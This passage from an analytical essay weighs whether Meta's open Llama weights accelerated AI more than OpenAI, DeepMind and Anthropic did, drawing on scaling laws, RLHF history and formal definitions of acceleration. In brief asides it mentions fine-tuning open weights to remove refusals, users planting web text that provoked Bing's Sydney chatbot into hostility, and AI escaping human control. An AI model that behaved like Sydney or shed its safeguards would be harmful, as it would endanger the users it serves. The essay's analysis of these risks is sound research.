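# Did Meta's Llama releases speed up AI more than the safety-motivated labs did?

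## The charge against the safety-motivated labs and the case against Meta

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began releasing the models in February 2023, and outsiders could obtain them and run them on their own machines. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which have built many of the most capable AI systems of the past decade, mostly kept theirs in-house. People who feared that advanced AI could escape human control helped start all three, and critics, some from the same circles, have accused the labs of hastening the technology they feared. Meta had no such origins, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, dismissed the fears. The question is whether Meta or these labs did more to speed up the field.

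### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a developer collects text from websites, books and computer code and splits it into short pieces, called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, which is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. For most of the models discussed here, this stage took the bulk of the compute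 (the arithmetic operations used in training) and therefore the bulk of the money.

Further training on a far smaller set of examples makes the base model usable. Both this step and the resulting model are called a fine-tune. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop, is especially relevant to the dispute. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

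The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can log what they do, refuse them, or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can distribute the weights. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 40 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can run the model without permission, study its inner workings, fine-tune it, even to the point where it no longer refuses harmful requests, and pass on copies that nobody can recall. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its training data and code stay secret. Meta at first gave Llama's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but they leaked within days, in March 2023.

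### The statement by Habryka and Pace

The best-known version of the charge comes from insiders. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace ran Lightcone, a Berkeley organisation that maintains the web forum LessWrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the forum around 2009, and it is the centre of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning and concerned from early on about the dangers of machines smarter than people. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed money and recruits to work on the same dangers. Lightcone also ran a shared office for people from both movements. In early 2023 it decided to close the office, and Habryka and Pace (2023) published their internal messages explaining why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

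In a sentence that others went on to quote, Habryka wrote that he thought the two communities and their ideas had played "a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs", meaning DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can.) He wrote that he would feel better about a world without any of these labs, though he was "quite uncertain" of this. He also believed that powerful AI was coming much sooner than it would have without the two communities.

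Habryka also guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and so drawn a great deal of investment into AI and perhaps set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In notes from October 2022 he had written that talk about the dangers of AGI seemed to make people keener to build it, and that people who worried about AGI accounted for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it. He allowed that their share of the progress might only reflect that these communities attract intelligent people who are open to odd ideas and would have done well in the field anyway, but he thought that somewhat less likely. Pace objected more to the labs' character, and listed OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among projects that drew on the communities' resources without sharing the values he cared about.

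All this is testimony from people who were well placed to know who had talked to whom, but much less able to know what would have happened otherwise. The messages contain no estimate of the speed-up. When pressed in the comments under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka said only that a speed-up of more than a decade was very unlikely. The messages date from 26 January 2023, about a month before Meta announced Llama, and Habryka was comparing the world with one that lacked the three labs, without considering Meta.

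The economist Tyler Cowen, who is far more optimistic about AI, quoted Habryka's sentence in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and congratulated the movements. He argued that an interest in funding AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, and that the "Doomsters" were in effect the greatest accelerationists of all. The philosopher Émile Torres reached the same verdict angrily in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, writing that without the doomers there would probably be no race to build AGI at all, a much stronger claim than Habryka's. But Torres is comparing the doomers with the self-described accelerationists who campaign for faster AI. They are a loose group of online enthusiasts, so having sped up AI more than they did is little evidence of having sped it up more than a company with Meta's money and engineers.

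### How each lab began

For DeepMind, the link was Shane Legg, who founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", and he had contributed to an earlier mailing list of Yudkowsky's. DeepMind also found investors through Yudkowsky's circle. As Torres tells it, Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had co-founded with the investor Peter Thiel and others, and Hassabis asked Thiel for backing afterwards. Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, also invested, but after the first round, and his fund ended up with about one per cent of the company.

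This probably explains the timing of DeepMind's first funding more than it explains the idea for the company. According to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg, he had read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil more than two decades earlier and come to expect human-level AI by about 2028. He began a doctorate in the subject in 2003, before LessWrong existed, and met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London.

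Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. That year Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk has long spoken in similar terms. Altman later said in a tweet, which Torres quotes, that Yudkowsky had interested many of the founders in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Torres reads the tweet as partly a taunt, aimed at Yudkowsky for complaining about a race he had helped to start. A taunt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Altman wrote in 2015.

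Of the three labs, Anthropic owes the most to the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, saying that they wanted to put safety first. Tallinn led its $124 million Series A, and many of its early staff were effective altruists. It is hard to picture the company without the founders, employees and capital that these communities supplied. But Anthropic was also the last of the three labs to be founded, and its founders had already done influential work at OpenAI, so it did not necessarily do the most to speed up the field.

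### The answer that points to Meta

Someone who accepts all these ties may still think the charge blames the wrong companies. The three labs kept the models that gave them their lead on their own servers. A competitor could learn from a published paper that a certain kind of model worked, but it still had to find the chips, data and engineers to build one. Llama spared people that work. Students, start-ups and foreign companies received a capable base model that Meta had paid for, and they could improve it and publish the result for the next group to build on. Meta also had less reason to hold anything back because LeCun, its senior AI scientist, thought talk of catastrophe was misguided. From July 2023, Meta deliberately gave the weights away, including for most commercial uses.

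An objection to this was in print before Llama existed. *Why release a large language model*, by EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in 2020 to copy OpenAI's GPT-3, defended the group's plan to publish the weights of large models. More than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3, the group argued, "was done the moment the paper was published", because the paper showed that a simple recipe worked, and anyone with enough money could then follow it. As proof that many already were, EleutherAI pointed to half a dozen large models from other developers, including PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0 in China. If this is right, the lab that first demonstrates a capability causes nearly all the acceleration, and Meta's releases added little.

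The 99 per cent figure is rhetoric, and the group was defending its own project. The argument also works best for wealthy organisations. People who could not afford to train a large model gained much more from a finished one than from knowing that one was possible. EleutherAI held that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, nearly anyone could, but the largest model it trained itself, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3.

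Another defence of Meta is that it wasn't seriously pursuing AGI. A contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, a discussion on LessWrong, was reasonably confident that no major organisation outside those three was following a serious plan to reach AGI, and saw a decent chance that the whole vision would fade if they closed. On that view, the labs that believe in AGI drive the frontier, and companies like Meta follow them. This may have been a fair description of the years before ChatGPT, but it has become much less plausible since. By the summer of 2026, Meta, Musk's xAI and at least one Chinese lab all had models that outranked Google's best.

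### Which labs count as safety-motivated

The label "safety-motivated" describes how the three labs began, but it may no longer fit them, and DeepMind is the most doubtful case. Google bought it in 2014. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026), Hassabis agreed to the sale on condition that the technology not be put to anything like military use. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

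That August, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Google named no new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab day to day, reports directly to Google's head, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

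In assigning credit or blame, the ownership matters more than the titles. Google had a large AI division of its own, whose researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and it merged that division with DeepMind in 2023. Much of what Google DeepMind has done since would have happened inside Google in some form even if Legg had never read Yudkowsky.

OpenAI, backed by about $13 billion from Microsoft, changed under commercial pressure. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later left, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI had faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had more and more say over what was appropriate to publish. This is one critic's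 account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Even if it is accurate, it does little to excuse OpenAI's earlier conduct, because the company released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, when the safety-minded board members were still in place.

Anthropic has faced the same suspicion almost from the start. Habryka worried that its plan amounted to trusting its leaders, and that without such trust it was one more player in an arms race. In 2026 Anthropic was the only large developer to keep its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon wanted it dropped, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The episode suggests that the founders' motives still affect how customers may use the models, but it is not evidence about how fast the company builds them.

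EleutherAI also doesn't fit the division, because it focused on safety but published its models' weights. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020, and *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, describes a focus on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from the start. By its own chronology, EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. The paper behind *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release* describes that model as, to its makers' knowledge, the largest of its type with public weights. They gave safety reasons for publishing it, arguing that researchers without rich employers cannot study the inside of a model available only through a paid service. But the group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

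So people who took the danger seriously were releasing model weights well before Meta was. EleutherAI never worked at the frontier, and it makes little sense to group it with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But its record shows that whether developers worried about the danger did not always determine whether they kept their models closed.

### Who leads in December 2026

In August 2026, Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest available model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google caught up in the autumn with its Gemini 4 models, and by December the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are the companies Habryka named almost four years earlier, with DeepMind now part of Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the frontier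 by some months. Meta did much to make open-weight models common, but it doesn't lead in either group.

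## What it means to speed up AI

When Habryka wrote that powerful AI was coming sooner because of the rationalists and effective altruists, he meant that they had brought forward the date when somebody first builds it. People who say Llama sped up AI usually mean that it gave more people access to a capable model. An actor can do a lot of either without doing the other.

### Four meanings of "accelerate"

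The most direct meaning is that someone reaches a capability earlier than anyone otherwise would have. Let C be a capability, such as writing a working program from a plain description, and let T(C) be the date when any developer first has a model that can do it. Then, for a given actor:

frontier acceleration = T(C) without the actor − T(C) with the actor

If a lab reaches C in March 2030, and nobody else would have reached it until September, its frontier acceleration is six months. The figure can be negative, for instance if the lab hired the best researchers in the field and set them to work on a dead end.

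"Accelerate" can also mean that many people can use the capability sooner. Let D(C,k) be the date by which k independent organisations can run a model with capability C on machines they control. Then:

diffusion acceleration = D(C,k) without the actor − D(C,k) with the actor

When k is 1, D equals T, so the two formulas differ only in how many organisations they count. The choice of k matters a lot. If five rich companies would each have trained such a model anyway, a free download changes nothing for k = 5, but it may save years for k = 5,000. The formula counts only organisations that can run the model themselves. It leaves out everyone who uses a model through a paid or free service hosted by the developer, because they never hold the weights. This favours Meta, since OpenAI reached most of its users through such services.

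In a third sense, speeding up AI means making the field cheaper to enter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models the AI performance a developer can reach as depending on the money spent on training compute, the arithmetic operations that money buys, and the performance those operations yield. Better chips provide more operations per dollar and better training methods get more performance from the same operations, so the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

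But the same improvements give the biggest spenders more performance for their money. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, who reach "Capability X" in that order. By the time the individual can afford it, the large developer is far ahead. A published training method can therefore bring forward both T and D.

Releasing a model's weights spares the recipients the entire cost of training it, but a developer that already has a better model gains very little. A release therefore mainly affects D, unless the recipients discover something that the leading developers can use.

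Finally, an actor can bring more money and rivalry into the field. A company that publishes nothing and gives nothing away may still persuade investors to fund larger training runs, or push a competitor to move faster. Because this causes the other three kinds of acceleration, adding it to them would count the same months twice. It may also affect some kinds of AI more than others. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes a fall in general funding from a shift of people and money away from the riskier kinds of work. An actor could likewise speed up language models by drawing researchers from other branches of AI, without speeding up the field as a whole.

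### Doing the work and making a difference

An actor contributes to a result by doing some of the work that produced it. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, gives the example of someone who takes a useful job that another applicant would otherwise have filled. That person's counterfactual effect is smaller than their contribution because the other applicant would have done some of the same work.

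Both formulas measure counterfactual effect, which is what a question about dates requires. But everyone's counterfactual effect can be near zero when any one of them would have produced the same result alone. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on how to share credit, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus at about the same time. Without either man, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual effect of roughly zero, even though the two together were responsible for it. The essay also supposes that ten people could each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 model and publish the copy, and that the first copy does all the damage. If all ten do so, none of them individually makes a difference.

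The essay's remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each actor's share is the average amount the total changes when that actor joins, taken over every possible order in which the actors could join one at a time. The shares always add up to the total, and each of the ten copiers gets a tenth of the blame. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it does not measure how much later something would have happened without a given actor.

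A comparison between Meta and the safety-motivated labs depends as much on how many labs are removed at once as on the method. Removing OpenAI alone might change little, because DeepMind would still be at work, but removing all three labs might change a great deal, just as removing both Newton and Leibniz would have. Habryka's charge was about all three, and adding up their separate counterfactual effects could give far too small a total to compare with Meta's effect.

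### A one-off jump or a faster rate

If a release puts AI months ahead of where it would otherwise be, that gain may or may not last ten years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes an "advancement", which shifts the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount, from a "speed-up", which compresses it. His curves plot how well humanity is doing over time, but the distinction applies equally well to the level of AI.

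Suppose that without some actor, AI would reach level *x*(*t*) after *t* years. An advancement of *a* years changes this to *x*(*t* + *a*), and every later milestone arrives *a* years early. A speed-up by a factor *g* changes it to *x*(*gt*), and a milestone that was *t* years away arrives *t*(1 − 1/*g*) years early. With *g* = 1.1, a milestone 11 months away comes one month early, and a milestone 11 years away comes one year early. An actor that permanently raised the rate of progress even slightly could eventually bring milestones forward by more than one that caused a large single jump.

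Ord warns, however, that many apparent speed-ups would have happened anyway, so whoever caused them only made them happen sooner. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. Suppose a lab discovers a method that doubles the pace of progress, and another lab would have found it two years later. In those two years, the field does work that would have taken four years at the old pace. The extra two years' worth of work would take only one year at the new pace, so every later milestone arrives one year early.

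A jump can also fade. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, added the delay to its forecasting model. Eli Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median estimate for the arrival of dangerous capabilities moved back by only two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

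Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimated that continuing this while AI increasingly develops itself would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a repeated 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

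These figures come from a model of the near future, so they are weak evidence of how much any lab sped up AI in 2020 or 2023. But they are a good reason not to assume that releasing a product three months early brings every later capability forward by three months. Other developers are working in the meantime, and much of their work doesn't depend on that product.

### Three test cases

Suppose a lab reaches C one week before a rival working on the same thing. Its frontier acceleration is only one week, even though it did all the work behind its own result. If nobody else would have reached C for another two years, the first lab's Shapley value is 52.5 weeks and the rival's is 51.5. Those values divide the credit more fairly, but they are a poor guide to how much difference the first lab made. The one-week figure is right only if the rival would have worked just as fast without competition.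 If competition made the rival hurry, C might have come months later without the first lab.

Suppose a company gives away a model two years behind the best. Its frontier acceleration is zero for anything the model can do, because another developer's model could already do it two years ago. Its diffusion acceleration could be large, since thousands of organisations may have been unable to afford to train such a model. But if another company would have released an equally good one three months later, the diffusion acceleration is three months, however many people downloaded the first. The release could still affect the frontier indirectly, through later discoveries by the model's users.

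The last case is a company whose product depends on a method that a lab published. Suppose the product would have come two years later if either the company or the lab had been missing. Then each has a counterfactual effect of two years, although together they brought the product forward by only two. The Shapley value gives them one year each. Both sped up the product, even though the company used the lab's idea and the lab never built the product. Their counterfactual effects aren't shares of a fixed number of months, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. If a second lab was about to publish the same method anyway, the first lab's counterfactual effect shrinks while the company's stays at two years.

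### How the same facts can produce two winners

In a hypothetical example, a lab that keeps its weights private is the first to reach capability C, in January 2030. A year later, a company trains a model that can do the same and releases the weights for free. Within two months, 1,000 organisations are running it.

| | Someone first reaches C | 1,000 organisations can run C |
|---|---|---|
| With both actors | January 2030 | March 2031 |
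| Without the lab | September 2030 | July 2031 |
| Without the company | January 2030 | March 2033 |

The lab sped up the frontier by eight months, and the company didn't speed it up at all. The company sped up diffusion by 24 months, and the lab sped it up by four, because the company learned from the lab's example and would otherwise have finished later. Someone could use this table to argue that either one "accelerated AI more."

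The order can also change with the next capability, C′. Suppose somebody reaches it in January 2032. Rivals have largely caught up with the lab by then, so without the lab C′ would have come only three months later. But one of the 1,000 organisations found a better training method while experimenting with the free weights, and the leading developers adopted it. Without the company, C′ would have come five months later. The company has now done more than the lab to speed up the frontier as well, though it has never had the best model. The case that Meta sped up the frontier depends heavily on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

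Anyone answering this question has to say which meaning of "speed up" they are using, and preferably which capability and period they mean too. Meta could have done more to put capable models in many people's hands, while the safety-motivated labs did more to make the most capable models arrive sooner.

### Why people worried about catastrophe usually mean the frontier

People who fear that an AI system could escape human control usually mean frontier acceleration when they talk about speeding up AI. The first system able to escape could cause a catastrophe, even if only one company has it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend most on compute. On this view, the important question is how many years remain before these capabilities appear, because researchers need that time to learn how to control such systems and governments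 need it to prepare.

The AI Futures Project's proposals follow the same reasoning. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed, which is T(C). It focuses on T(C) to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

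In Ord's framework, the value of speeding up progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If progress comes a year earlier but the end does not, for example because an asteroid causes it, people trade a year at today's level for an extra year at the final, presumably better, level. But if the technology itself causes the end, that may also come a year earlier, and humanity loses about a year at its present level. Ord notes that the result could still be positive if moving faster also skipped some of the danger. Some defenders of the labs argue instead that faster progress now means slower progress later.

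For people who worry more about terrorists or criminals, the gap between the two dates, D(C,k) − T(C), may matter most. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how long a harmful capability takes to spread from the leading developer that discovers it to people who would misuse it. In the invented example, the company's release cuts that gap from 38 months to 14. The lab lengthens it from 10 months to 14, but only because it brings T(C) forward by more than D(C,k).

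## What the safety-motivated labs added to frontier research

By the time Llama appeared, OpenAI and DeepMind had shown that language models keep improving as they grow, published formulas for scaling them up, and worked out how to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, whose founders had done much of this work at OpenAI, continued it from 2021. Any of these results could count as speeding up frontier research if nobody else would have reached it as soon.

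Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes the fullest recent case that the labs sped up the frontier in the name of safety. It argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the line between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its safety team, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. His essay is one participant's account and relies heavily on memory and private conversations, which he often flags with phrases like "my understanding is". He objects that people who meant to put safety ahead of capabilities did the reverse, and that almost nobody held them to account. He doesn't claim that faster AI has been bad for the world, which he thinks he can't judge reliably.

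### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, then pushed to make it much bigger, partly because he wanted to train language models on human feedback and the existing ones were too weak for that to be worthwhile. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes, that he wanted a model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the same project, recalled that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

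GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Amodei led the effort to train it on 10,000 Nvidia chips. Hao reports that researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips large-scale. GPT-3 showed that a base model of this size could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Many people at OpenAI had doubted that such a big jump would work, which is some evidence that nobody else was about to produce the same result.

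The safety argument was only one of the reasons for building GPT-3. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Ngo understands that Amodei also hoped to widen OpenAI's lead over China. The safety researchers disagreed about scaling. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. OpenAI might well have built GPT-3 without the safety argument, though perhaps not as early without Amodei.

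DeepMind came to language models late. Hassabis and other senior scientists there expected intelligence to come from agents learning in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. In 2019 Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and argued that text already contains much of what people know about the world. He also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival tipped DeepMind toward language models. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which reached 280 billion weights. If Mallaby is right, a safety researcher's move helped bring DeepMind into competition with OpenAI on large language models.

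### The scaling laws and Chinchilla

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its training text and its compute grow. For compute *C*, spent as efficiently as possible, the curve was roughly

error = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

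where *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a drop of 11 per cent. The drop is small, but it is predictable. A lab can train a few cheap models, draw the curve through them, and estimate what a model costing a thousand times more will achieve before paying for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends a model's error as a way to forecast how strong it will be after this first stage of training.

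Ngo thinks the 2020 paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. He at first cited its publication as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold anything back, but withdrew the criticism after seeing further evidence. He also says he is inclined to approve of scientific communication.

The paper advised developers on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so increasing one means reducing the other. Kaplan and his co-authors favoured larger models: with ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

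In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this, finding that size and text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be √10, or about 3.2, times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much text. In practice, the rule is about 20 tokens per weight. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the formula gives 120*N*² operations. Setting that equal to Gopher's compute, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, gives *N* ≈ 70 billion weights and *D* ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained a model with those dimensions, called Chinchilla. It did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run.

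*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the training budgets typical of 2023, switching from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Later researchers traced the error in OpenAI's rule to its experiments, which used small models, left some of the weights out of the count and kept one training setting fixed when it should have varied. DeepMind's 2022 contribution was therefore partly a correction of advice that OpenAI, another safety-motivated lab, had given the field in 2020. How much the correction mattered depends on how many developers had followed OpenAI's advice, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

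Someone else might also have found the *Scaling Laws* and Chinchilla results soon afterward. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that the mistake in *Scaling Laws* lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Once it mattered, DeepMind found it fairly quickly, and another developer working at that scale would have had the same reason to look.

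### From text predictor to assistant

RLHF began as a safety project. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he wanted to study how to train AI on human judgements of its actions, because he expected simple versions of this to fail in instructive ways as systems became more capable. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the approach was impractical because human judgements are expensive. His team first succeeded in 2017, on simple simulated tasks. A prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up, and Irving's group finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

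The work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them before applying RLHF. The contractors who judged the results preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. For requests like these, a final stage of training that took comparatively little compute improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

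The smaller model had become better at doing what people asked, but not more knowledgeable. The comparison is also biased in its favor, since OpenAI had trained it to please this kind of judge. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, raised this objection with Ngo, who found it plausible but thought it did little to weaken his argument.

DeepMind and Anthropic built similar assistants. Irving led the work on DeepMind's Sparrow, and Hassabis later admitted that he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he concluded. Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, proposed a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to make it safe, rather than making an existing one safer. Anthropic argued in the paper that alignment research had been speculative only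 because researchers lacked capable general systems to study, and that they no longer had this excuse. That is a reasonable scientific position, but it commits anyone who holds it to building capable systems.

Ngo's other main example is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, told colleagues that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

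### Did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not that important to the business, because a developer could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good conversations. He judged that an earlier OpenAI model tuned by imitation was only modestly worse than its successor tuned with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had built it for conversation and let anyone use it, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. In his view, people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

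Habryka replied under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This overstates RLHF's role because, as Christiano pointed out, OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. Habryka's argument about control was better. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he expected that to be much harder to prevent by training on examples alone. Another commenter suggested that RLHF and training on examples alone produce good answers of similar quality but differ more in how often they produce bad ones, which large companies worry about before a launch.

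Microsoft provided something like a test in February 2023, when it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and was hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka relied on that guess in calling the product "economically unviable". Ngo uses the same example. But Branwen's guess may be wrong, and Sydney also differed from ChatGPT because it searched the web, where users planted text to provoke it.

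Ngo's other evidence is the InstructGPT result, which he thinks refutes the claim that imitation would have done as well as RLHF. He says the 175-billion-weight model had already been trained on examples of good answers. But OpenAI's statement of the result mentions only "a 175B GPT-3 model", and OpenAI's paper lists plain GPT-3 and the version trained on examples as separate models. If the comparison was with plain GPT-3, it measures the combined benefit of imitation and RLHF, so it can't show how much RLHF added.

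Christiano also thought that somebody would have used RLHF sooner or later. He believed that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without the earlier work. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had a working RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving led that project too, so it supports his broader point. Ngo similarly observes that, across all three labs, the people who were supposedly going to do the work anyway were mostly other alignment researchers, who also told themselves that someone else would do it. As with Newton and Leibniz, each may have made little difference individually, even if the group made a large one.

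Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his figures makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later added a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. None of these figures comes from a model that anyone could check, but even the largest is less than four months.

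Christiano also conceded that the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models in the first place, and that RLHF was a lesser matter. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are therefore more important than RLHF to the comparison with Meta.

### The overhang defence

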